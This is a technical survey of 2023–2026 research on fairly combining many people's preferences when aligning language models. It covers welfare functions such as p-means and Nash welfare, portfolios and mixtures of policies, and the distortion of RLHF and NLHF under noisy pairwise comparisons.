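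Their experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, which are criteria for a good answer rather than groups of people. With p = 1/2 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, projection optimisation came within 0.015 of the target set after seven rounds. The distance was 0.078 when averaging the parameters of the separate models and 0.103 when combining the policies with fixed weights. Training directly on a merged reward did far worse, at 1.314, possibly because the researchers had to set negative rewards to zero, which leaves the model nothing to learn from them.

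The new method had the smallest distance in nine of the ten settings the paper reports for this p. Some margins were tiny. With equal weights on harmlessness and humour, its distance was 0.720, against 0.723 for fixed weights. Distance measures only how close a policy came to one chosen target, so these figures do not show how its mean, Nash welfare and minimum compare.

The same framework covers groups that agree on how harmless or helpful an answer is but disagree about how much each quality matters. Each group has its own target set, and a developer can look for a policy close to the region where all the sets overlap, or minimise a combination of the distances to each one. The developer can estimate how much each quality matters to a group by recording which quality its members mention when they explain a choice.

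### How many questions to ask each person

All these methods require information about how preferences vary between people, which ordinary training data may not contain. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, worked out how many comparisons each person must answer. In their model, a list of d numbers describes each response, another describes each person's tastes, and the person's utility from a response is the dot product of the two lists.

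With one comparison from each of many people, a developer can find their average tastes, and so the response with the highest mean utility, but cannot measure inequality. Suppose half the population wants exactly the opposite of what the other half wants. Every comparison then splits evenly, whatever the two halves disagree about, and every response has a mean utility of zero. The developer cannot tell a response that divides people sharply from one that leaves everyone indifferent.

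Two comparisons per person solve this problem in principle, because they show whether people who share one preference also share another. Ge and colleagues prove that they are enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. A single question about whether someone strongly prefers a response is also enough, for almost any definition of "strongly". But standard datasets often leave out who answered which question, so developers cannot match two answers from the same person even when the data contain both.

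To estimate Nash welfare, Ge and colleagues replace the logarithm of utility with a polynomial of degree k. The average of this polynomial depends only on the first k moments of the distribution of tastes, which are averages of products of up to k taste numbers. If r is the highest possible utility divided by the lowest, the error in the average logarithm is at most

(√r − 1)/(k + 1) × (1 − 2/(√r + 1))ᵏ.

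Four moments bring the error down to 0.025, or about 2.5 per cent of the geometric mean, when r is 9, but the same accuracy takes about 160 when r is 10,000. Nash welfare is therefore hardest to estimate when somebody's utility may be close to zero, which is also when it can differ most from the mean.

The moments have to be estimated from a limited number of people. For the fourth moment, the number of people that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as d² if each person answers four comparisons. If each person answers two, the proven bound grows as d¹⁴, which is too large to be useful for descriptions of realistic length. The model also gives everyone's taste vector the same length, so it assumes a common scale for utility.

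### Choosing whom to ask

Human answers are expensive, so some developers use an AI model to guess most people's preferences and collect real answers for only a fraction of the comparisons. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare function to decide whose guessed preferences to replace with real answers. A person's utility is the accuracy of the preference labels that represent them in the training data.

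Their algorithm collects one answer at a time, always choosing the comparison that would raise estimated welfare most. The gain from asking a person is approximately

(expected error removed) × (priority weight) × (current accuracy + ε)^(ρ − 1).

The parameter ρ works like p in the p-means, and ε is a small constant. When ρ is below 1, the last factor is larger for people the current labels represent poorly. A developer can also raise the priority weight of a chosen group. Greedy selection maximizes the estimated welfare exactly, because each further answer from the same person adds no more than the one before.

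The researchers tested this on collections of invented people with synthetic preferences and obtained true labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. In the African collection, maximising the mean raised average label accuracy from 81.9 to 90.4 per cent, and accuracy for the worst-represented tenth from 77.1 to 87.5 per cent. Doubling the priority of a chosen group and setting ρ to −5 raised that group's accuracy by a further 4 points and lowered the overall average by only 0.14 points.

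With equal priorities, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 helped the worst-represented tenth of people by at most 0.29 points in any of the four main collections. Maximising the mean had already directed many questions to badly represented people, since their labels had the most errors to correct.

### How far apart the optima are in practice

The DeepMind experiment scored statements on the mean, the product and the minimum of real people's ratings, and found no reliable disadvantage to choosing by the mean. But it compared only 16 drafts at a time from a model trained to find agreement, so it cannot rule out larger differences among responses the model never wrote.

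Ding and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on labels collected under four welfare settings. They measured how well it predicted preferences on average, for the worst-predicted tenth and for the chosen group. On two datasets, changing the welfare setting moved each score by at most 0.13 percentage points, while selecting with the new algorithm instead of at random or by a standard measure of uncertainty gained at least 0.37 points. The welfare function affected only a fifth of the labels, so this result is weak evidence about methods that build the welfare function into the training objective.

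Much larger gaps appear in simulated worlds where an agent divides its effort between competing goals. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that harvest four crops, among other tasks. Each crop is treated as a stakeholder, and welfare is a weighted sum of the crops' rewards, with the most weight on the lowest. This welfare function is therefore a combination of the prefix sums and belongs to the symmetric concave class.

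The method leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices as it acts. A second, smaller network estimates how each action would affect final welfare, and the adjustment makes actions with high estimates more likely. The network must account for the rewards each stakeholder has already received. If two stakeholders have 10 and 2, the next unit should go to the second, but if those totals were swapped, it should go to the first, even though the agent's surroundings are identical.

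The table gives the total reward, followed by the reward from the worst-off crop, for three standard learning algorithms.

| Learning algorithm | Trained for the total | Adjusted while acting | Trained for fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 804 / 0.03 | 483 / 52.1 |
| A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 695 / 0.02 | 614 / 0.00 |
| DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 639 / 0.22 | 619 / 0.05 |

The PPO agent trained for fairness has the best minimum by far, and its total is within a factor of 1.7 of the highest in the table. The adjusted PPO agent has the highest total, but its minimum is less than a thousandth of the best. Choosing between the two by coin toss would come within a factor of 2 of the best on both measures.

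These gaps result from both real conflict between objectives and failures of training. The adjusted agents earned higher totals than agents trained only to maximise the total, so the agents trained on the total had not reached the utilitarian optimum. Two of the three agents trained for fairness left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. In another of Siddique and colleagues' simulations, which balances sea otters against the abalone they eat, adjustment substantially raised the smaller population and kept the total competitive.

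### Evidence from human ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of human ratings among these studies. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of a model's responses to prompts about gender, covering five qualities that included toxicity and emotional awareness. People disagreed about 85 per cent of the responses. Men, for example, rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did.

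The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling the disagreement. Ali and colleagues report these average changes in toxicity:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

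Part of the difference comes from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as keeping one per response, and requiring unanimity discards roughly six out of seven responses. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because each produces at most one rating per response. Averaging still reduced toxicity by nearly 50% more than majority voting did, so how developers combine ratings does change a model's behaviour.

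The five treatments combine opinions about whether a response is toxic. None is a welfare function over people's interests, because a person may judge a response toxic without being worse off for it. The study measured the results with another language model's toxicity scores, which agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. It did not ask the people in each group how well the trained models served them.

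Training on one group's ratings had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding emotional awareness as a second goal shrank that reduction to 0.159 without reliably improving emotional awareness.

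*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) combines judgements by having a jury of personal reward models vote on candidate responses. In tests with simulated annotators, both the jury's members and the voting rule could substantially affect which response won.

### Learned rewards are not people's utilities

The gap between two responses' reward scores depends on how much a group agrees as well as on how much its members care. Under the usual statistical model, if 99 per cent of a group's answers favour one response, that response scores ln 99, or about 4.6, higher than the other. If 60 per cent favour it, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A divided group therefore appears to have little at stake, even if everyone in it feels strongly. A model trained on the mean of such rewards will tend to favour the responses preferred by groups that agree among themselves.

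People in the same group often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each of their groups, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and found values between 0.33 and 0.44. Maximising the minimum over groups protects the group with the lowest average reward, but a person who disagrees with the rest of their group may still get nothing.

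Developers must also choose a zero point for each reward function. Xiong and Singh assume in their theory that every reward function has the same average under some baseline policy, so the smallest reward belongs to whoever has gained least over the baseline. This convention hides whether the baseline already served one group badly.

Experiments also tend to use the same kind of proxy for training and testing. Xiong and Singh scored their models with the reward models that defined the training goal, so a response that exploits a flaw in a reward model would count as a success. Ding and colleagues asked 13 people to rank responses written by their trained models. On average, the raters ranked responses from the proposed method about level with those from training on every true label and above those from random selection. But the raters were judging what would suit an invented person rather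 than reporting how well a response served their own interests.

The small number of rewards also limits these tests. Xiong and Singh's reported comparisons at p = 1/2 balance two rewards at a time. With two stakeholders and non-negative utilities, some policy always achieves an approximation factor of 2 for all symmetric concave welfare functions at once. A good compromise between two rewards is therefore unsurprising, and it cannot show how quickly the best factor grows when thousands of people with different needs share one model.

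## One mixed policy or a small set of policies (2023–2026)

When thousands of people share a model, Goel and Meyerson's theorem guarantees one policy whose approximation factor is at most 2 + 2⌊log₂ I⌋ for every symmetric concave welfare function. The inhomogeneity I is the highest achievable average utility divided by the highest achievable minimum utility. No published paper appears to have applied this theorem to training a language model. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) come close in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. They train small sets of language models, but cite Goel and Meyerson only for the idea of keeping a few good solutions.

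Applying the theorem would mean training one policy to maximize the minimum utility and a few more to maximize the total utility of the k worst-off, for well-chosen values of k, and then choosing at random which policy answers. If I is 1,000, ten policies are enough and the factor is at most 20. This guarantee depends on the theorem's premises.

### Checking the premises

Convexity is the easiest premise to satisfy, because a developer can always randomise between policies. A KL limit doesn't change this. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes KL-constrained training as maximising expected reward within a set KL divergence of the reference model. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) imposes the constraint separately for each prompt. In both versions, mixing two permitted policies gives another permitted policy, because the KL divergence is a sum of terms t ln(t/r),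 which are convex in the new probability t for a fixed reference probability r. For example, if the reference model picks each of two responses half the time, a policy that always gives the same response has a divergence of 0.69, whichever response it gives. An even mixture of the two such policies is the reference model, with a divergence of zero.

A very tight limit makes the theorem almost unnecessary. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the limit is 0.02, Pinsker's inequality implies that nobody's expected utility can change by more than 0.1. If the reference model gives everyone at least 0.3, no permitted policy can give anyone more than 4/3 of what it gives them, so the reference model is within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum for every welfare function in the class.

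A developer can always mix two policies by keeping both models and drawing one at random for each conversation, which is different from averaging their parameters. A single model may be able to replace this lottery. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can in a simplified setting where the model chooses between two responses to each query. A list of features describes each response, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The model scores the responses using its own weights, and a logistic curve turns the difference in scores into a probability of choosing each response.

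They summarise a model by its "impact". To compute it, they multiply the feature difference between the two responses to each query by how far the model's choice probability is from one half, then average over queries. A person's welfare is the dot product of their weights and the impact. The achievable impacts form a convex set, and each impact in its interior can be produced by some parameter setting. A single model can therefore usually give each person the same expected welfare as a lottery over several people's ideal models. If the lottery's impact lies on the boundary of the set, a single model can get arbitrarily close to it. The single model may answer particular queries with different probabilities from the lottery, since only the averages have to match. The result is exact when training changes only the weights on fixed features, and approximate when it changes the features too.

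The premise that utilities are non-negative is a bigger problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to choosing a response at random, so it can be negative. Suppose the first response is worth 100 more than the second to one person, and the second is worth 1 more than the first to another. Always giving the first response gives them welfare of 50 and −0.5, for a total of 49.5. Letting each person's ideal model answer half the time amounts to choosing at random, so both get zero and the loss can't be expressed as a finite factor. If each person's worse response counted as zero instead, the same lottery would reach at least half of the best total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with their baseline, the loss from lotteries over people's ideal models has no general upper bound.

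Moving the zero point down to each person's worst outcome would make every utility non-negative but would also make the guarantee nearly worthless. In this setup, the worst outcome is as far below random choice as the best is above it. Random choice would therefore give everyone half of their maximum, so a model that ignored its users would be within a factor of 2 of the best for every welfare function in the class.

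A better repair is to allow only policies that leave nobody worse off than random choice. The utilities of these policies still form a convex set and are now non-negative, so the theorem applies as long as some policy makes everyone better off. However, "best" now means best among policies that harm nobody. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such welfare floors using preferences about model responses from 2,387 people. The utilitarian optimum, standard RLHF and an even lottery over everyone's ideal models all left some people worse off than random choice. Setting a floor kept everyone from falling below it but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's floors were hard to meet.

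The theorem also needs utilities that are known and comparable, which learned rewards do not provide.

A single mixed policy can maximize every welfare function in the class under the extra condition that the participants are interchangeable. Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026) study such systems, including taxi fleets, in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*. A planner can take any policy and assign the drivers' roles at random. Each driver's expected payoff is then the average payoff under the original policy, and because the welfare functions are concave, none of them falls. A utilitarian optimum has the highest average, so with roles shuffled it is optimal for the whole class. This result does not carry over to a chatbot's users, who are not interchangeable because they want different things.

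### A portfolio for every p-mean

For reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues (2025) compute a portfolio, a small set of policies, rather than one policy meant to satisfy every welfare function. For each p ≤ 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a p-mean within a factor α of the best.

Let B(p) be the best achievable p-mean. Neither B(p) nor the p-mean of any fixed policy falls as p rises. With N stakeholders, the algorithm uses these facts as follows.

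1. Start at p₀ = −ln N/ln α and train the best policy for p₀. At or below p₀, a p-mean is at most α times the minimum, so this policy covers every p from minus infinity to p₀.
2. Find how far up the newest policy remains good enough. If its score at some point a is at least B(b)/α, it covers everything from a to b. Begin with a at the current p and b at 1.
3. If the test fails, try the midpoint q. Move a up to q if the policy's score at a is at least B(q)/√α, and otherwise move b down to q. Then test again.
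4. When the test succeeds, stop if b is 1. Otherwise train the best policy for b, add it to the portfolio and return to the second step.

The portfolio stays small because B rises by a factor of at least √α between one member and the next. If all rewards lie between L and U, B can rise by at most κ = U/L in total, so the portfolio has at most

1 + 2 ln κ/ln α

members. For κ = 1,000, that is 20 policies at α = 2 and 145 at α = 1.1. The number of stakeholders does not appear in the formula. When the p-means apply to expected utilities, the inhomogeneity I can replace κ, because B starts no lower than the best minimum and ends at the best average.

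In the example with three responses worth 12, 4 and 1, each to a different stakeholder, the max-min optimum gives every stakeholder 0.75, so it scores 0.75 at every p. The best achievable score, B(p), rises from 0.75 to 4 and passes 1.5 at about p = 0.3, so the max-min optimum is within a factor of 2 of the best up to that point. The best lottery for p = 0.3 gives the responses probabilities of about 0.51, 0.32 and 0.18, and it stays within a factor of 1.6 of the best from there to p = 1. For every p up to 1, at least one of these two lotteries is within a factor of 2 of the best.

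The algorithm works whether the planner applies the p-mean to expected totals or scores each run and then averages the scores, since both kinds of score rise with p. Kim and colleagues tested it in three settings. In the first, which scored each run separately, a taxi on a six-by-six grid divided its time between four routes. The other two used expected totals. In one, an agency divided aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The other used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers in weekly automated voice messages. Its health workers can also phone a limited number of women each week, and a policy decides whom they call.

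The table shows the worst factor over all tested values of p. Its last column is for a portfolio of the same size as the largest one, but with randomly drawn values of p.

| Setting | One policy | Two | Three | Largest portfolio | Random values of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.00 (5 policies) | 1.12 |
| Health calls | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 (7 policies) | 1.05 |
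| Taxi | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.03 | 1.01 (10 policies) | 1.54 |

In the taxi experiment, the factor went back up to 1.15 with eight policies, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. In all three experiments, they chose from a fixed set of already trained policies, so the factors do not measure how far the chosen policies fall short of what further training could achieve.

Line search takes a lot of computation, because finding B at each new value of p means solving another optimisation problem. Finding the seven health policies required solving 69 of them. A simpler method, which repeatedly splits the range of p where coverage looks weakest, required only seven and still reached a factor of 1.01.

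For the health programme, Kim and colleagues set a factor of at most 1.67, and the algorithm returned three policies. The charts a decision-maker would see compare how well each policy serves women of different ages and levels of education, relative to a baseline policy. Staff can then debate which groups should get more calls instead of which value of p to use. Yet in the table a single policy is within 8 per cent of the best on every p-mean, so the case for offering three here depends more on who benefits from each than on the welfare scores.

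### Portfolios of language models

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* builds portfolios for weighted sums of rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and allows for a KL penalty. The method lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and discards redundant models. With four rewards, the grid had 14,911 points, but the method trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five.

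Evenly spaced weights are a poor substitute for this search. On the question "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", a model with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same response as one with all the weight on the second reward. The portfolio method instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a response clearly different from those of models with all the weight on either reward.

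*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains when such a menu is worth having. If the objective is known and stable, training directly on it works well. If the right weights become clear only later, training on one set of weights with a weak KL penalty works poorly, because the model puts nearly all its probability on the best responses for those weights and loses the alternatives.

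A portfolio needs more policies to cover every weighted sum than to cover every p-mean, because the weights can single out any one reward. The proven limit on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of rewards, but more slowly if each user cares about only a few of them.

A portfolio for weighted sums may also contain no policy that does well on the minimum. In the example with three responses, there are three policies that each always give a single response, and for any weighted sum at least one of them is optimal. They therefore form a perfect portfolio for weighted sums, but each leaves two stakeholders with nothing.

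### Turning a portfolio into one policy

Mixing the members of a portfolio evenly gives a single policy that protects every p-mean at once. Let the K members have non-negative utility vectors U¹, …, Uᴷ with average Ū, and for a given p let Uʲ be the member within a factor α of the best. Everyone has at least Uʲ/K under the mixture, because the other members contribute nothing negative. Therefore

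Mₚ(Ū) ≥ Mₚ(Uʲ/K) = Mₚ(Uʲ)/K ≥ B(p)/(Kα).

So the mixture has a factor of at most Kα for every p at or below 1. The bound also holds if the planner scores each run and then averages, because the mixture's score is then the average of its members' scores. Mixing the two lotteries from the three-response example gives utilities of about (3.42, 1.01, 0.46). The mixture's actual factor is 2.45 for the whole symmetric concave class, compared with the bound of 4.

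If a planner adds a member to the portfolio each time B(p) doubles, about log₂ I members cover all the p-means within a factor of 2, and mixing them gives a factor of about 2 log₂ I. This argument is nearly the same as the one for the logarithmic theorem, except that Goel and Meyerson's doubling rule steps through k instead of p. The table gives the guarantees for I = 1,000 when the planner places the members as well as possible. The line search may need up to twice as many members.

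| Approach | Policies needed | Welfare functions covered | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of prefix-sum optima | 10 | Every symmetric concave function | 20 |
| Portfolio with α = 2 | 10 | Every p-mean, by a suitable member | 2 |
| Even mixture of that portfolio | 10 | Every p-mean | 20 |
| Even mixture of a portfolio with α = 1.1 | 73 | Every p-mean | 80 |

A mixed portfolio thus has no better guarantee than Goel and Meyerson's mixture, and it covers fewer welfare functions. A finer portfolio has a worse guarantee, because each member is chosen with lower probability. The portfolio's advantage is the factor of 2, which holds only if someone picks the right member.

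Mixing a portfolio for weighted sums gives a stronger result, provided that utilities are non-negative and the portfolio's only error is the factor α. For each person, one of the weighted sums puts all the weight on them, so the mixture gives everyone at least 1/(Kα) of their own maximum. The factor Kα then holds for the whole symmetric concave class. In the example, an even mixture of the three fixed responses is the Nash optimum, and its factor of 2.25 is within the limit of 3. The drawback is that K may be very large.

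### Why mixing fails for costs

Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, study portfolios for problems in which people bear costs. One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has 100 identical jobs and 100 workers. One worker takes an hour per job and the others take ten. Giving every job to the fast worker keeps the total at 100 hours, but that worker does all of them. Giving each worker one job keeps the largest load at 10 hours.

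No schedule keeps both the largest load and the total hours close to their minimums. If the fast worker gets at least 50 jobs, the largest load is at least 50 hours, five times the smallest possible. If the fast worker gets fewer, the others together work more than 500 hours, more than five times the smallest possible total. The same calculation applies to the expected number of jobs, so choosing the schedule at random does not help.

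A portfolio helps. For identical jobs and d workers, Gupta and colleagues find a set of about log d schedules that, for every cost measure in a broad family, includes one within any chosen constant factor above 4 of the optimum. Each measure is a weighted sum of the workers' loads, with the most weight on the largest load, the next most on the second largest, and so on. In some cases, nearly that many schedules are necessary.

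Portfolios also lack a guarantee that single solutions have. If a single solution is within a factor α of optimal on the largest cost, on the sum of the two largest, and so on up to the total, it is within α of optimal on every symmetric norm, a class of cost measures that includes these weighted sums. A portfolio may contain an optimal solution for each of those totals and still have no good solution for a measure that combines them. One solution may do badly on the largest costs and another on the overall total, while the best compromise is missing. Gupta and colleagues give an example with three solutions in which the resulting loss grows as a power of the number of people.

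Wider problems can require a large portfolio. Gupta and colleagues construct cases with d people in which even an approximation factor proportional to log d requires a number of solutions that grows faster than any power of log d. Each solution in the construction has a matching cost measure on which it scores a low value L and every other solution scores at least S, where S/L grows like the square of log d.

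Mixing solutions cannot make this portfolio smaller. People's costs are in the same order in every solution, so a mixture's cost is the weighted average of its solutions' costs. If more than a quarter of the weight is on the wrong solutions, the cost is at least S/4. So to do well on a measure, a mixture must put at least three quarters of its weight on the matching solution, and no mixture can do that for two measures. If these were benefits instead of costs, putting a quarter of the weight on a good solution would guarantee a quarter of its value, regardless of the rest of the mixture.

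Some problems do allow a single compromise, for reasons unrelated to mixing. When the aim is to minimize the time people wait for their jobs to finish, a planner can find the schedule that completes the most jobs within one hour, then the most within two hours, four hours and so on, and run these schedules one after another. If another plan finishes some number of jobs by time T, this one finishes at least as many by 4T. It is therefore within a factor of 4 of the best possible on every symmetric norm of the waiting times.

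### Living with a mixture or choosing from a menu

A mixed policy balances people's expected utilities, but each conversation still gets only one response. If a developer mixes ten policies evenly and only one of them serves a student who wants to know which grants to apply for, a student who asks once has about a one in ten chance of getting a useful answer.

A developer could draw a policy for each conversation, for each user or once for everybody. All three give each person the same expected utility in advance, so the guarantees for p-means of expected utilities are also the same. But drawing for each conversation spreads good and bad answers over time, while drawing for each user leaves some people permanently with a policy that does not suit them. A single draw at launch would do the same to whole groups. A developer who cares about these differences also needs an ex post measure.

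Shapira and colleagues also describe the option of showing several good responses when people legitimately disagree. In the three-response example, showing all three would let every stakeholder use the one they value, giving utilities of (12, 4, 1) minus the effort of reading, and no lottery comes close to that. But this works only where each reader can ignore the responses meant for others, so it cannot settle a decision that everyone must share, such as whom a health worker should call.

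Someone still has to choose a policy from the portfolio. If users choose for themselves, different groups get different policies. If the developer chooses one policy for everyone, the factor α holds only for the values of p that this policy covers, and people who favour another p may find the policy very bad. The developer has then still picked a welfare function, though with a clearer view of its consequences.

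A mixture does not remove that power, because someone still sets the probabilities, the zero points and any floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that standard RLHF already involves such choices implicitly, through who labels the data. They leave open who should make these choices.

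## What pairwise comparisons can guarantee in model training (2023–2026)

A developer who mixes policies or builds a portfolio needs to know people's utilities, but most developers have only choices between pairs of responses, and few from any one person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the example of LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two answers is better. Its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

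The choices are also noisy. They are almost random when people hardly care which of two responses they get, and become more consistent as people care more. How often a group picks one response over another is therefore evidence of how strongly its members feel, which rankings do not show.

### A model of noisy choices

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility a training method can lose when it learns from such choices. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and picks response x over response y with probability

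σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to each user separately. β measures how strongly a user's choices depend on differences in utility. At β = 5, a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time, but picks a response whose utility is 0.1 higher only 62 per cent of the time.

The developer collects comparisons from a very large number of users and trains a policy that must stay within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best policy within that limit to that of the trained policy. This setup assumes that β and the utility scale from 0 to 1 mean the same for everyone, and therefore that utilities are comparable across users.

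### Borda count and maximal lotteries

If RLHF can assign each response any score, training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn competitor equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by Borda count. Without a KL limit, RLHF then always gives the response with the highest Borda count.

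This ranking depends on which competitors are in the data. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others. Real reward models also compute scores from shared features, so changing one response's score changes others. As a result, a model may score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, an order that no symmetric concave welfare function would justify.

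Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, does not use scores. Its name refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. In NLHF's game, two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and a random user picks the better one. NLHF looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, usually by training a model against versions of itself. Without a KL limit, such a policy is a maximal lottery, a concept from voting theory that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965.

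The two methods differ most clearly when majorities form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3, with the last beating the first. To fit these choices, a reward model would have to score each response ln 2 higher than the next, which is impossible because the differences around a cycle add up to zero. The maximal lottery gives each response one third of the time, and no response beats it on average. The paper also shows that a more detailed representation of responses can make the problem worse for a reward model, because it separates responses that a coarser one treats as identical and can expose more cycles.

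### The optimal guarantee for average utility

Gölz and colleagues found these limits on distortion when β is large:

| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

None of NLHF's figures depends on the number of responses, whereas with full rankings and normalised utilities the distortion must grow like √m.

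The proof for NLHF replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4 per unit of utility. As the utility gap grows to 1, the curve flattens and rises by a total of only c = σ(β) − 1/2. It follows that, for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u − cv.

If u ≥ v, the curve lies below its tangent, so the left side is at most (β/4)(u − v), and c is at most β/4. If u < v, the left side is at most c(u − v), because the curve is at least as far from 1/2 as the straight line to its end.

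Now let u be a user's utility from a response that NLHF produces, and v the same user's utility from a response that the best permitted policy produces. NLHF wins at least half of these comparisons on average, so the left side has an average of at least zero. The right side must then also average at least zero, which gives

best average utility / NLHF's average utility ≤ (β/4)/c = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

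NLHF's factor is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 (1.25/0.493) at β = 5, and 5.00 at β = 10. The argument works with any KL limit because the benchmark policy is one of the opponents that NLHF has to match. The proof for RLHF without a KL limit uses the straight-line bounds twice, so its factor is the square of NLHF's, or 6.4 at β = 5.

### Why no method can do better

More data will not remove the loss, because different populations can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose β = 5 and one of many responses is special. About 20 per cent of users value it at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Against any other response, the special one wins 99.3 per cent of the time among the minority and 38 per cent among the majority, so it wins half the time overall. The other responses also win half the time against one another.

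Every comparison is therefore equally likely to go either way, so the data can't be used to identify the special response. Yet its average utility is about 0.20, against 0.08 for each of the others, a factor of 2.48. Making the majority's utilities smaller, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the ties, brings the factor arbitrarily close to 2.53. With enough responses to choose from, guessing hardly helps, so no method can guarantee a smaller factor than NLHF does.

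This argument assumes one comparison per user. With two or more, a method could in principle detect that the users who reject one response also reject others. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit holds for any method that gives a response at most 1/m of the probability whenever it loses to every other response by a majority. RLHF and NLHF both do this when there is no KL constraint.

### When the comparisons come from the wrong responses

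RLHF can do far worse when a KL limit keeps it away from the responses that dominate its data. In an example with β = 5 and three responses, 97 per cent of users value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the remaining 3 per cent value only b, at 1. In the data, c appears 200 times as often as a or b, so the scores of a and b depend mainly on how they fare against c. Response b beats c in 3.6 per cent of comparisons and a beats c in 3.2 per cent, so b scores higher than a.

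Suppose the reference model gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. A KL limit of 0.69 lets training move nearly all the probability to a or b, but hardly any to c. RLHF selects b, although a's average utility is 0.194, about 6.5 times b's 0.03. NLHF selects a, which wins 71 per cent of direct comparisons with b. At β = 10, a minority of one in 5,000 and even more lopsided data raise RLHF's utility ratio to about 500.

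*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the mismatch between the data and the reference model. For a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme scores, distortion grows roughly as β times B in a representative range of KL penalties, where B limits the gap between the logarithm of a response's frequency in the data and the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, the same growth rate as NLHF's. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential loss by asking people to compare responses drawn from the model about to be trained, a precaution that NLHF's guarantee does not need.

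### Getting closer to the mean

A worst-case factor of 2.53 does not rule out methods that do better on typical populations. To find one, Aouad and colleagues first examined whose preferences RLHF underweights. They proved that RLHF estimates a weighted average of people's tastes when utility is linear in a response's features and the feature differences follow a normal distribution. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices, which is 0.25 for someone who chooses by coin toss and 0.007 for someone who picks the same response 99.3 per cent of the time. RLHF therefore gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences.

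Their "sign estimator" fits scores whose order matches as many individual choices as possible, ignoring the size of the score differences. If people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric, with each deviation as common as an equal one in the opposite direction, the response most people prefer in each pair also has the higher average utility. One choice per person is then enough to recover the order of the average utilities. In a simulation that used AI stand-ins for real survey participants and did not assume symmetry, the estimator's ranking differed from the population's average preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, against 12 per cent for RLHF.

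Symmetry fails when a minority has the most at stake. In one of Aouad and colleagues' examples, 70 per cent of people slightly prefer the first of two options and 30 per cent strongly prefer the second. If the minority's preference is ten times as strong, the first option can still win 51 per cent of comparisons. RLHF picks it, and so would the sign estimator and NLHF. On a scale from 0 to 1 with β = 10, average utility is 0.07 for the first option and 0.30 for the second, a loss by a factor of 4.3, which is within NLHF's guarantee of 5.

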